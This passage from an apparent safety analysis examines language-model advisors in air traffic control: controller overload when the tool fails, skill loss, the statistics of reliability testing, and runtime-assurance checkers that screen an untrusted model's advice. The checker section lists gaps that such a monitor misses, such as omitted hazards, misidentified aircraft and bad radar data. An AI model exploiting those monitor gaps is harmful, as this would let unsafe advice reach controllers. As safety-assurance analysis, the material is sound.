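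Neither announcement gives the number of participants, the condition their results were compared with, or how long they sustained the highest traffic level. The "up to" figure could come from the best run alone. DIRC also handles some aircraft itself, so the result doesn't show how much traffic controllers could manage with an advisor that leaves every instruction to them. Even if the 25% figure were well documented, it would apply only while the tool was working.

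### When the tool fails at the peak

If a sector accepts 125 aircraft but its two controllers can handle only 100 without the tool, a tool failure at the peak leaves them with 25 too many. They cannot safely fall back to manual control, because the aircraft are already in the air. If the tool has also replaced one of the controllers, and the other can manage only 80 aircraft alone, that controller has 45 too many.

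The length of the overload depends on how fast the sector empties. The number of aircraft in a sector is the number arriving per hour multiplied by the time each one stays. In this invented example, each aircraft stays for 12 minutes, or a fifth of an hour:

| Staffing | Aircraft per hour | Aircraft in the sector at once |
|---|---|---|
| Two controllers without the tool | 40 | 8 |
| One controller without the tool | 32 | 6.4 |
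| One controller with the tool | 50 | 10 |

Suppose the tool fails with 10 aircraft in the sector, and neighbouring sectors need five minutes to stop sending more. After that, one aircraft leaves every 72 seconds. A controller working alone would be over their limit for more than nine minutes, six times the warning time that the COOPANS conflict alert gives. If the neighbouring sectors only slowed the flow to 32 aircraft an hour instead of stopping it, the overload would last 17 minutes.

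Declared limits include a margin, so exceeding one doesn't immediately cause a collision. But the controller would need that margin to rebuild a mental picture of the traffic.

*Vergleich verschiedener Degradierungsverfahren hoher Automatisierungsstufen in der Flugsicherung* (Diedrich, 2026), a student report from DLR, estimates how early DIRC should start handing over a conflict it can't solve. The report allows about 3 seconds for the controller to react to the alarm, 2 to decide and 11 to speak to the pilot. The pilot's response and the manoeuvre take another 151 seconds, for a total of 167. The report assumes that the ordinary conflict alert would start 120 seconds before the conflict. To finish by then, DIRC would have to begin the handover 287 seconds before the conflict.

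The estimate of almost five minutes may still be too low. Diedrich lists gathering information as a necessary step but gives it no separate time, and a controller who has not been handling the two aircraft would most need to do it. The estimate also adds up average times, so many real handovers would take longer.

If part of DIRC fails, his recommended procedure returns all of DIRC's aircraft to the controller within 30 seconds. This makes responsibility clear but increases the controller's workload almost at once. He leaves open how a sector should make up for the lost capacity if DIRC fails completely.

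One fallback is to open more sectors so that each controller has fewer aircraft, but this can depend on equipment too. On 7 December 2013, the main, standby and back-up servers that configured controllers' communication panels all failed during an update at Swanwick, in southern England. NATS (2014) reports that the part of the centre handling upper airspace could not expand from its five night sectors to the usual 20 to 25 for the day. Controllers could still talk to aircraft. The failure also came before the daytime peak, so there was still time to keep extra traffic out, which there would not be if an advisor failed at the peak.

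ARGOS has a more promising safeguard. According to Diedrich, Eurocontrol designs its automatic solutions so that traffic stays safe for a period after an unexpected event, while the controller gets back into the loop. An authority would need to know that period in minutes and compare it with how long the overload lasts.

There is a strong financial incentive to use saved time to handle more traffic or reduce team sizes. *Cost-Effectiveness of the “Digital Air Traffic Controller”* (Engel, Jung and Wozny, 2025) estimates that European air traffic control delays cost airlines about €1.9 billion a year, and that employing controllers costs about €2.9 billion a year. An applicant who assumes that controllers have spare time to check advice should therefore have to state the traffic level and staffing at which this is true.

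### What pilots forget

Airline pilots have worked with extensive automation for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. They removed first the autopilot and then the display that shows pilots where to steer, and counted significant errors in speed, altitude and course, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

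The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft well, even when they said they rarely practised. According to *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015), they had more trouble with cognitive tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of the aircraft's position is "flat-out intellectual work". Research from the 1970s had similarly found that pilots who took a break from flying kept well-learned motor skills but lost cognitive ones within months.

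This is worrying for air traffic control, where nearly all the skill is cognitive. But the simulator test of 16 pilots had no record of their earlier ability, so it can't show how much skill they had lost or whether automation was the cause.

Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep their cognitive skills better if they stay actively engaged while the automation works. Partly for this reason, Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues are developing rules for moving tasks between air traffic controllers and software (*Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, 2026). Controllers who use such a system would still need to be tested without it months later, because people can feel engaged while their skills decline.

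### The endoscopists

The best-known evidence on skill loss from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI tools mark suspicious areas on the screen. One measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it only on certain dates. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). This drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained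 after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

Other changes could explain some or all of the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 of the examinations in the study before AI and 1,382 afterwards, so the doctors may have been more hurried and the patients may have differed in ways the researchers did not record. There are no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, which would happen if those rates were high partly by chance. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

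The detection rate in examinations with AI was 25.3%, also lower than the rate before the centres had AI, which is another reason for doubt. Either the tool made up for only part of a real decline in the doctors' performance, or something else reduced detection in both groups.

The closest thing to a replication, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), had a different result. In that study, 13 Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI and after its removal. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

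| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first and last phases. But the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a loss almost as large as the one in Poland.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors alternated between working with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A decline that appears during regular use might fade once the tool is gone. Budzyń and colleagues cite experiments consistent with a change in attention. People moved their eyes less when AI was looking for polyps, and readers of mammograms detected less when they expected help from AI.

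A controller whose advisor suddenly fails is more like the Polish doctors. Attention might recover after a few weeks without the tool, but that would be little help during the failure.

Other evidence from colonoscopy is more encouraging. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this "a reassuring signal". But doctors may improve for other reasons over three years, which could hide a loss of skill from using AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study.

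There is even less direct evidence about controllers. The DLR simulations tested controllers while they had software support, but did not compare their unaided skill before and after months of using it. The findings on pilots and doctors justify measuring skill loss among controllers, but they can't be used to predict its size.

### Skills that trainees never learn

An experienced controller may lose a skill by relying on an advisor, but a trainee who always has an advisor may never learn it. A lost skill shows up as a drop from an earlier score, whereas a trainee has no earlier score to compare against and may look competent until the advisor fails. A refresher exercise may restore a lost skill but can't replace months of missing instruction.

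People may still learn a task when they train with AI. In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors improved while they had AI, and there was no sign that their unaided work suffered, although the improvement did not clearly last. Some of them performed only 14 to 25 examinations in the final phase. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better quality in later examinations by doctors who had trained with AI, but the study included only six doctors.

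These tools give alerts rather than advisories, though. A trainee who is told "turn left heading 270" gets less practice at working out turns. It would be safer to require trainees to pass the normal simulator course without the advisor before teaching them to use it and reject its mistakes.

An air traffic organisation could also lose skills gradually without any individual getting worse, because the staff change. Everyone in the control room in the first year would have learned to work without the advisor, but fifteen years later many of the controllers might never have done so. If a test in the first year showed that controllers could cope when the advisor failed, it would then be weak evidence about the staff on duty.

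### What to measure

It is sensible to require controllers to work regularly without the advisor, but the number of hours is a poor measure of whether they are keeping their skills. The Polish doctors worked without AI in 47% of their examinations after it was introduced, and their unaided detection still fell. An air traffic organisation should score controllers in unaided simulator exercises before they receive the advisor and every six months afterwards. The exercises should test whether controllers keep aircraft apart, how early they notice conflicts and whether their first solution works. If some control rooms receive the advisor later than others, the organisation can compare them to separate skill loss from changes that affect everyone.

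Practising in live traffic is risky because controllers may be less attentive than before they had the advisor. They should practise live when traffic is light and use a simulator for heavy traffic.

In recovery tests, assessors should switch off the advisor without warning at the highest permitted traffic level. They can record any loss of separation and how long the controller takes to form a safe plan for every aircraft. They should report results for the slowest controllers, since an average would hide them. In some tests, they should leave the last suggestion on the screen after the advisor stops working, because a frozen display is harder to notice than a blank one.

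The test should use people who have worked with the advisor for months. Participants in an early trial still have the skills and habits they developed without it, so they will probably recover better than they would a year later. The organisation should therefore repeat the test and include controllers who trained after the advisor arrived.

The traffic limit should normally be what the staff on duty can manage without the tool. For the example sector, that is 40 aircraft an hour with two controllers and 32 with one, even if 50 is comfortable with the tool. If controllers' scores without the tool fall, the limit should be lowered too.

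An organisation that wants a higher limit should have to show that it can remove the excess traffic before the controller is overwhelmed. With one controller and 50 aircraft an hour, the traffic would have to stay safe for more than nine minutes with little help from the controller, even if neighbouring sectors stopped sending aircraft after five minutes. Extra staff could shorten this period, but only if they were already in the control room and could open another sector without the failed equipment.

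## How much testing would show that the advice is safe enough?

If an advisor handles 300,000 independent and representative cases without a dangerous error, its rate of dangerous errors is very probably below one in 100,000. At four seconds per answer, one computer could run that many simulated cases in two weeks. It is much harder to show that the cases represent real traffic and that the scoring would have caught every dangerous error. Even a perfect result is weak evidence that the next version of the model is safe.

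### The rule of three

Suppose an advisor makes a dangerous error with probability *p* in each case, and no case affects another. The probability of *n* cases without an error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After a clean test, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* that would give such a clean result only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

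*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, testers need about 300,000 cases with no unsafe advice to show that the rate of unsafe advice is below one in 100,000. A control centre with 20 sectors open 24 hours a day, each receiving ten suggestions an hour, would collect that many cases in about two months.

The usual limit for a whole aircraft system whose failure would be hazardous is one dangerous error per 10 million hours. Showing that the advice meets this target requires 30 million hours without a dangerous error, which would take the same centre 171 years. At ten suggestions an hour, the target allows one dangerous error in 100 million suggestions, which is 1,000 times stricter.

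A good advisor can fail the test through bad luck. If its true error rate were one in 200,000, half the limit, it would get through 300,000 cases without an error only 22% of the time. At a tenth of the limit, it would pass 74% of the time. An applicant should therefore aim for an error rate well below the limit or plan a longer test that allows a few errors.

Testers also need a written definition of failure that covers lateness. *On the Reliability of AI Planning Software in Real-Time Applications* (Chen, Bastani and Tsao, 1995) defines reliability as the probability that a system plans and carries out a response before a deadline, so a perfect turn that comes too late counts as a failure.

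### After an error

Each error in the test raises the number of cases required for the same conclusion:

| Dangerous errors seen | Cases required to show a rate below one in 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 630,000 |
| 3 | 775,000 |

Testers have to choose the row in advance. If they plan for 300,000 cases but continue to 474,000 whenever they see one error, an advisor whose error rate is exactly at the limit gets two chances and passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

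The table also assumes that nobody changes the advisor after an error, but engineers would normally try to fix it. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that a fix can introduce a new fault and that there is no limit to how much worse the software could become. Another long run without failures seems to be the only way to gain confidence in the fix. The count should therefore normally restart at zero after a change to the prompt or the model.

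Repairs also bring smaller and smaller gains, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, engineers at first had to test for 22 times the mean time between failures that they achieved. By the end, they had to test for 70 times the mean time they had achieved by then.

### The limits of testing

Two papers from 1993 explain why testing can't establish the lowest failure rates. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that should fail in no more than one in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, it would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies being tested at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average, and one failure is too few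 for a good estimate.

Extrapolating from earlier repairs doesn't help much. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to the failure rate of an experimental program, which had fallen steeply as programmers removed the first six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson gave 27 versions of one program a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Showing that joint failures are rare enough would take as much testing as showing that a single program's failures are.

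Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion through probability. If an observer knows only that a system has run for a certain time without failing, there is an even chance that it will run for that long again without failing. Anyone who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must therefore first watch the system run for a billion hours without failure, or have strong reasons for confidence before the test starts.

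Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one failure over 30 years. The aviation software standard of the time set no numerical limit for software errors, because no method could reliably check whether software met one. Littlewood and Strigini objected that this meant demanding a very low failure rate and then accepting "some other, insufficient method of certification".

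The argument is correct about testing in real time, but Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that engineers can test much faster than the systems normally run. They doubted that this would help real-time systems, which in their examples handle ten inputs a second. An advisor that makes ten suggestions an hour is closer to the exception. The stricter target requires 300 million clean suggestions. At four seconds per suggestion, 1,000 copies of the advisor could produce that many suggestions in two weeks.

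In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini look back at their earlier paper and agree that faster computers have made very large simulated tests feasible. They say that the main doubts then concern the simulator and the "oracle", the procedure that decides whether each answer was right. If an assessor took two minutes per suggestion, 300,000 suggestions would take 10,000 hours, or about six working years. Much larger tests have to rely on automatic scoring.

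If the scoring program catches only 80% of dangerous errors, 300,000 clean results show that the error rate is below one in 80,000 instead of one in 100,000. That loss is tolerable, but the program might also miss a whole type of error. For example, if it doesn't check for restricted airspace, it will pass every turn into that airspace, and testing more cases won't reveal the problem.

### Starting with prior evidence

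Testers usually have some evidence about a system before they test it. Bayesian inference combines that evidence with the test results, but it normally requires assessors to assign a probability to every possible failure rate before testing. Few assessors could justify all of those probabilities, and the conclusion depends heavily on them when a test has no failures.

Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessor might only state 90% confidence that the error rate is at or below some very good level, *ε*. The method then considers every set of probabilities that fits this statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion. If the assessor's prior confidence is *θ*, the confidence that the rate is no higher than *p* after *n* clean cases is at least

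*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* / [ *θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)^*n* ]

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to self-driving cars. The rule of three requires 275 million miles without a fatal accident to show with 95% confidence that the cars cause no more fatal accidents per mile than human drivers. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than humans needs 69 million miles, while one who is only 10% confident needs 476 million.

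The formula gives a similar pattern for an advisor with a limit of one dangerous error in 100,000:

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most one in 10 million | Clean cases required |
|---|---|
| 10% | 519,000 |
| 50% | 297,000 |
| 90% | 75,000 |

The 90% confidence needs its own evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that for cars this evidence could come from simple safety subsystems that don't use machine learning and that engineers can check by conventional methods. Nothing comparable supports such confidence in a language model by itself. In the tests described earlier, models made serious mistakes in at least a few per cent of cases, so there would be little basis for believing in an error rate of one in 10 million.

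A strong prior belief also increases the amount of testing needed after a failure. For a limit of 4.12 fatal accidents per billion miles, the 90% prior would require about 190 million miles without an accident. After one accident, it requires 3.88 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion for an assessor who starts from a neutral position. An accident would be extremely unlikely if the cars were as good as the assessor believed, so a single accident greatly weakens that belief.

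The quality of the records matters too. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studied monitors that decide whether to interrupt a car's planned manoeuvre. It found that when failure records don't distinguish false alarms from misses, even an assessor who tries to be cautious can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. An advisor's records should likewise separate wrong advice from late or unneeded advice.

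If the controller follows a suggested turn and the aircraft stay apart, recordings of live traffic also can't show what would have happened without the turn. Salako and Muhammad describe using simulation to reconstruct the missing outcome, but this adds the simulator's errors to the evidence.

### Concentrating on hard cases

Most traffic is easy, so testers could save effort by choosing difficult cases more often than they occur and then correcting for this in the calculation. Statisticians call this importance sampling. It resembles the testing of ACAS X on artificial encounters, and it can greatly improve an estimate when testers know where the failures are.

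Testing mostly hard cases doesn't by itself reduce the number of tests needed to show that failures are absent. Suppose 1% of conflicts are hard, perhaps because a third aircraft is nearby. If every dangerous error occurred in these, 3,000 clean hard cases would be enough to show an overall rate below one in 100,000. But testers would need 297,000 clean ordinary cases to set the same limit on errors there, which brings the total back to 300,000. They can run fewer tests only if they have another reason to believe that the ordinary cases are safe. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) makes the general point that weighting can't replace observations from conditions that the test leaves out.

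Zhao compares the search for faults to driving lessons, in which an instructor repeats the manoeuvres that a learner finds difficult. A reliability test is more like a driving exam. A search that finds many faults doesn't show how often the software will fail in use. In a study of large IBM products, about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing 100 of these would prevent one failure every 50 years, whereas removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten in that time.

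### Accepting a higher error rate

At the limit of one error in 100,000 suggestions, the control centre with 20 sectors would receive a dangerous suggestion about every three weeks. That rate is acceptable only if other safeguards stop nearly all of the dangerous suggestions. If an automatic check and the controller together stopped 99 out of 100, one would get through about every six years.

The rule of three also applies to these other barriers. To show with 95% confidence that the barriers miss no more than 1% of errors, testers would have to plant about 300 realistic errors and see the barriers catch every one. Controllers alone are unlikely to pass this test, since the doctors in the earlier studies followed at least a quarter of the wrong advice they received.

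Multiplying the barriers' miss rates is risky because the barriers, like separately written programs, may fail on the same cases. If the check misses one error in 30 and controllers miss 30%, multiplying gives a combined miss rate of one in 100. But the errors the check misses may also be the hardest for controllers to notice. If controllers miss all of those, the combined rate is one in 30, and a dangerous suggestion gets through about every 21 months.

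The nuclear industry has long designed around this limit. Littlewood and Strigini report that British guidelines did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. A plant that needed better protection had to get it from separate safety mechanisms. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that choosing a less demanding target is a social and political decision about acceptable risk. An authority that accepts a less demanding target for an advisor should say so openly, because the test results can't justify the choice.

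### Why language models are harder to test

The rule of three assumes that the test cases are independent and drawn from the conditions of real use, and that the advisor stays the same. Zhao argues that these ideas remain valid for language models but that their assumptions are much harder to meet.

Testers can generate 300,000 cases by varying the callsigns, speeds and wording of 3,000 recorded conflicts 100 times each. But a model that misunderstands a conflict will tend to misunderstand many of its variations. A standard rough correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of variations of each conflict and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 300,000 cases count as about 27,500 independent ones, and a test with no failures shows a failure rate below one in 9,000. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using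 Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to results that depend on each other.

Different models can also make the same mistakes. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested 34 models on 200 questions and found that dangerous errors clustered on a few questions. All 34 models got the riskiest question wrong, and 33 chose a dangerous answer. Using a second language model to check the first could therefore add much less protection than their separate error rates suggest.

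Prompt wording is another source of variation that conventional software largely avoids. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning altered Llama 2's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. That was an older model under unusual conditions, but a good test result with one prompt template still applies only to that template. Testers therefore have to vary the phrasing, order and layout of prompts in the proportions expected in service.

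If testers run each of 300,000 different cases once, just as the advisor would meet them in service, the measured failure rate already accounts for random variation in the advisor's output. But rerunning a failed case once and getting a good answer does not show that the fault is gone. A model that fails a case 1% of the time will pass a single rerun 99% of the time, and showing that the rate is now below 1% takes about 300 reruns without a failure. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found harmful or otherwise unwanted responses about 5.5% of the time even with the model set to choose the most likely text each time, and warns against relying on three or fewer samples per prompt.

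The mix of cases can matter more than any of this. Zhao reports that GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. If nine-tenths of a user's work resembled the first test and the rest resembled the second, the model would answer 87% of cases correctly, but with an even mix it would answer only 73% correctly. Controllers might consult an advisor most in storms, so a test that reproduced a normal year's traffic could underestimate how often they would get bad advice.

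Finally, suppliers may update an advisor after it is approved, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026). If a supplier released a new version every two months, the live test of each version at the 20-sector centre would finish just as the next one arrived.

After an update, some of the old evidence may still count, depending on how sure the assessor is that the update did not make the system less safe. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a car has completed the required 69 million miles when its developers replace the software. If the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe, the car needs no further testing. At 99% confidence, it needs 19 million more miles, and at 80%, about 170 million. That is more than the original 69 million because only part of the strong prior belief about the old version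 carries over to the new one. Since retraining a language model can change any answer, 99% confidence would be hard to defend without repeating most of the tests.

### Testing a machine like a trainee

Instructors judge whether trainee controllers' technique is sound by watching them work for a limited time, which covers fewer than 300,000 cases. *Machine Basic Training*, which adapts the NATS course for software, uses the same approach. Carvell and colleagues started with the 39 training objectives that instructors assess through practical exercises, such as identifying separation problems and issuing clearances in time, and removed or simplified those outside the core task. In each of the three 30-minute exercises, instructors grade every area on a four-point scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved". They look for repeated errors or poor technique and apply no fixed pass mark.

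Such a test depends on instructors agreeing with each other. To check this, at least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 recorded runs, some by human trainees and some by software. The average correlation between two instructors' scores was 0.59, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. They agreed at least as much on the software runs as on the human ones. This agreement is clearly better than chance, and Carvell and colleagues call it strong, but the instructors still disagreed enough that a borderline result could depend on which of them scored it.

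The two programs, neither of them a language model, were the rule-based Hawk and Falcon, which searches for efficient flight paths.

| Program and date | Areas passed | Areas failed |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

A candidate must be satisfactory in every area, so both programs failed. Falcon had no loss of separation in any exercise, but it failed on safety because it sometimes relied on aircraft flying as predicted, when a slow pilot response or a change in the wind could have brought them too close. A report on Hawk also noted that separation was maintained throughout, but listed one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation.

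By the rule of three, 90 minutes without a loss of separation shows only that the rate of such losses is below two per hour, which is too weak a bound to be useful. In these reports, the instructors nevertheless found seven safety faults in Hawk's control, because they judged each instruction by what could have gone wrong. An exam judged by experts can therefore reject a poor advisor long before a statistical test would.

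Hawk's improvement is encouraging, but some of it may come from tailoring the program to the test exercises. The developers changed Hawk in response to the first reports, and the paper doesn't mention new exercises for the second round.

Passing the exam would also be weaker evidence for a machine than for a person, because instructors have no record of how language models perform afterwards. Littlewood and Strigini give a simple formula for estimating the chance of success from such a record. If nothing else is known, after *n* successes in *n* attempts, the expected chance that the next one succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If 500 earlier graduates had all proved competent, the chance that the next one would too would be 99.8%. For the first language model that passes, *n* is zero, so the chance is one half. The human record can't be used for language models, because the formula applies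 only to candidates that are alike in relevant ways.

The exercises cover a narrow range of conditions. They use a fictional sector, and wind can be switched off if a program can't handle it. In checks against the training college's simulator, more than 92% of aircraft in each exercise stayed within the researchers' limits of 2.5 nautical miles and 500 feet. This compares two simulators, so it doesn't establish how closely either matches real traffic. The same project has built a simulation of real British airspace, but Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) don't yet claim in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* to have shown that it is accurate enough for its intended uses.

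The biggest difference is the scale of use. Suppose a controller has a blind spot that leads to one dangerous decision in 100,000. At 2,000 such decisions a year, the controller would make that mistake once in 50 years. A language model with the same blind spot would affect every sector at once, so the 20-sector centre would encounter the mistake every three weeks. The exam was designed to admit one person at a time to a workforce whose members have different weaknesses, whereas approving a model introduces the same weaknesses at every position.

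## What can automatic checks around the model guarantee?

A separate program can keep a language model's advice off the screen whenever the radar data show that following it would bring two aircraft too close. This guarantee doesn't depend on trusting the model. However, it covers only what the program calculates, not hazards missing from the model's advice or errors in the radar data. Statistical methods that let a model withhold doubtful answers give weaker guarantees, which can fail in rare emergencies.

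### An untrusted advisor and a simple checker

Runtime assurance uses an independent, simpler component to check outputs during operation and block or replace unsafe ones. *ASTM F3269* (Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues) traces the idea to a 1998 design for control systems. Engineers who can't verify a complicated program may still be able to verify a simple one that supervises it.

The relevant standard is ASTM F3269, whose current edition is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It divides the system into five parts:

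| Part | Job | In a conflict advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Does the work, without having met the usual assurance standards | The language model |
| Input manager | Checks incoming data | Software that rejects impossible radar positions |
| Safety monitor | Decides whether the output is acceptable | A program that predicts the result of each proposed turn |
| Switch | Selects which output to use | The program that controls the advice panel |
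| Recovery function | Keeps the system safe when the monitor rejects the output | The controller, working from the normal display |

One of the standard's examples is a system on F-16 fighters that takes control just before the aircraft would hit the ground, then returns control to the pilot. Here, the pilot is the unassured "complex function". An advisor's checker has less power, because it can withhold a bad suggestion but can't fly the aircraft. ASTM wrote the standard for drones, but says it may also suit ground systems and that a person may serve as the recovery function.

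The standard limits operation to conditions in which both a monitor and a recovery function work. If a controller alone can handle 32 aircraft an hour but the sector accepts 50 because of the advisor, there is no working recovery function at the peak. The system is then operating outside those conditions, even if the monitor is perfect.

### Checking one proposal

Suppose two aircraft are at the same height, each flying at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute. One is heading north. The other is 32 miles east and 30 miles north of it, heading west. If nobody acts, they will pass 1.4 miles apart in just under four minutes. The model proposes turning the northbound aircraft 20 degrees to the right.

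1. Ordinary software extracts the callsign and heading from the model's answer. It rejects the answer if either is missing or if no such aircraft is in the sector.
2. A deterministic conflict probe predicts both flight paths. It assumes that the turn takes effect 45 seconds after the advice appears, to allow for the controller, the pilot and the turn itself.
3. The probe calculates how close the aircraft will come, then does the same for every other aircraft nearby. The proposal passes if each pair always has at least 5 nautical miles or 1,000 feet between them.
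4. If the proposal passes before a deadline, it appears on the screen. Otherwise, the controller sees the normal display.

For aircraft at the same height, the closest distance is

|*x* *v*<sub>y</sub> − *y* *v*<sub>x</sub>| / √(*v*<sub>x</sub>² + *v*<sub>y</sub>²)

where *x* and *y* give the second aircraft's position relative to the first when the turn takes effect, and *v*<sub>x</sub> and *v*<sub>y</sub> give its relative velocity. After 45 seconds, the second aircraft is 26 miles east and 24 miles north of the first. With the new heading, its relative velocity is −10.7 miles a minute eastwards and −7.5 northwards. The closest distance is 4.7 miles, so the proposal fails.

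An immediate turn would have left 6.2 miles, so a probe that ignored the delay would have approved this proposal. A 30-degree turn leaves 7.8 miles even with the delay and passes if no other aircraft is in the way.

The probe should require more than 5 miles, since its predictions are never exact. An unexpected 10-knot wind would move an aircraft about half a mile before the closest approach. The standard distinguishes the limit that the system must never cross from a stricter threshold, which could be 6 miles here, at which the monitor steps in. A stricter threshold also blocks more good advice, so ASTM tells designers to specify an acceptable false-alarm rate.

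The probe doesn't replace the controller's own check, because the controller may know something that the probe's radar data don't show, such as a pilot's recent request to avoid a storm.

### Deadlines and expiry

In the illustrative 90-second timeline, advice must be on the screen by second 25 to leave the controller the full 20 seconds set aside for it. The software should discard later advice, even if it is correct, because reading it would use up time the controller needs for their own plan. With a slow model, a strict deadline could leave the panel empty much of the time.

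The check should use the latest radar data rather than the data the model received, because an aircraft at 480 knots covers 2 nautical miles in 15 seconds. ASTM requires designers to account for every delay from the first sensor reading to the end of the recovery. For an advisor, those delays include the age of the radar data and the time the controller takes to read the advice.

Advice that was good when it appeared can also expire. In the example, each ten-second delay in the 30-degree turn reduces the closest distance by about half a mile. With a 6-mile threshold, the turn still passes if the controller starts up to about 35 seconds later than the probe assumed. The software can calculate this time limit and mark the suggestion as expired once it passes. If it only removed the text, a controller who had already read it might still give the instruction.

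### What the checker misses

A proposal can pass the check and still be part of a dangerous situation:

| Problem | Example | Why the check doesn't stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted hazard | The model solves one conflict and doesn't mention another | There is no proposal to test |
| Misidentified aircraft | The model gives one aircraft the descent that another pilot requested | The descent is safe for the aircraft named |
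| Wrong input data | A transponder reports the wrong height | The probe uses the same height |
| Safe but disruptive instruction | A turn sends an aircraft into the next sector before its controller has agreed | The aircraft stay far enough apart |
| Distraction | Advice appears while the controller is correcting a pilot's readback | The probe only predicts flight paths |
| Silence taken for safety | A proposal fails, and the controller thinks the empty panel means there is no conflict | Blocking the proposal is what left the panel empty |

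Designers can narrow some of these gaps. A probe that continuously examines all traffic, as existing conflict alerts do, can find conflicts the model omitted. The checker can require each proposal to solve the conflict that prompted it, which would stop a harmless turn for the wrong aircraft. An input manager can reject a position report that shows an aircraft jumping 3 miles in 4 seconds, because that would require a speed of 2,700 knots. But a height that is wrong by 700 feet would probably get through because it is believable.

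Checks that run after the controller speaks don't close the remaining gaps. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes two in use today, the pilot's readback and the short-term conflict alert. A readback can reveal that the pilot misheard a heading, but a pilot can correctly read back a bad heading. The conflict alert relies on radar-type data, so it may share the probe's errors.

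The quality of the model still matters. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is dangerous in a way that the checker can't detect. If half of all proposals pass the check, one displayed proposal in 500 is dangerous. If a worse model gets only a tenth of its proposals through, and the software keeps requesting proposals until one passes, the share of displayed proposals that are dangerous rises to one in 100. ASTM therefore warns designers not to use runtime assurance as a substitute for good design of the complex function.

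### Which assurance level the model still needs

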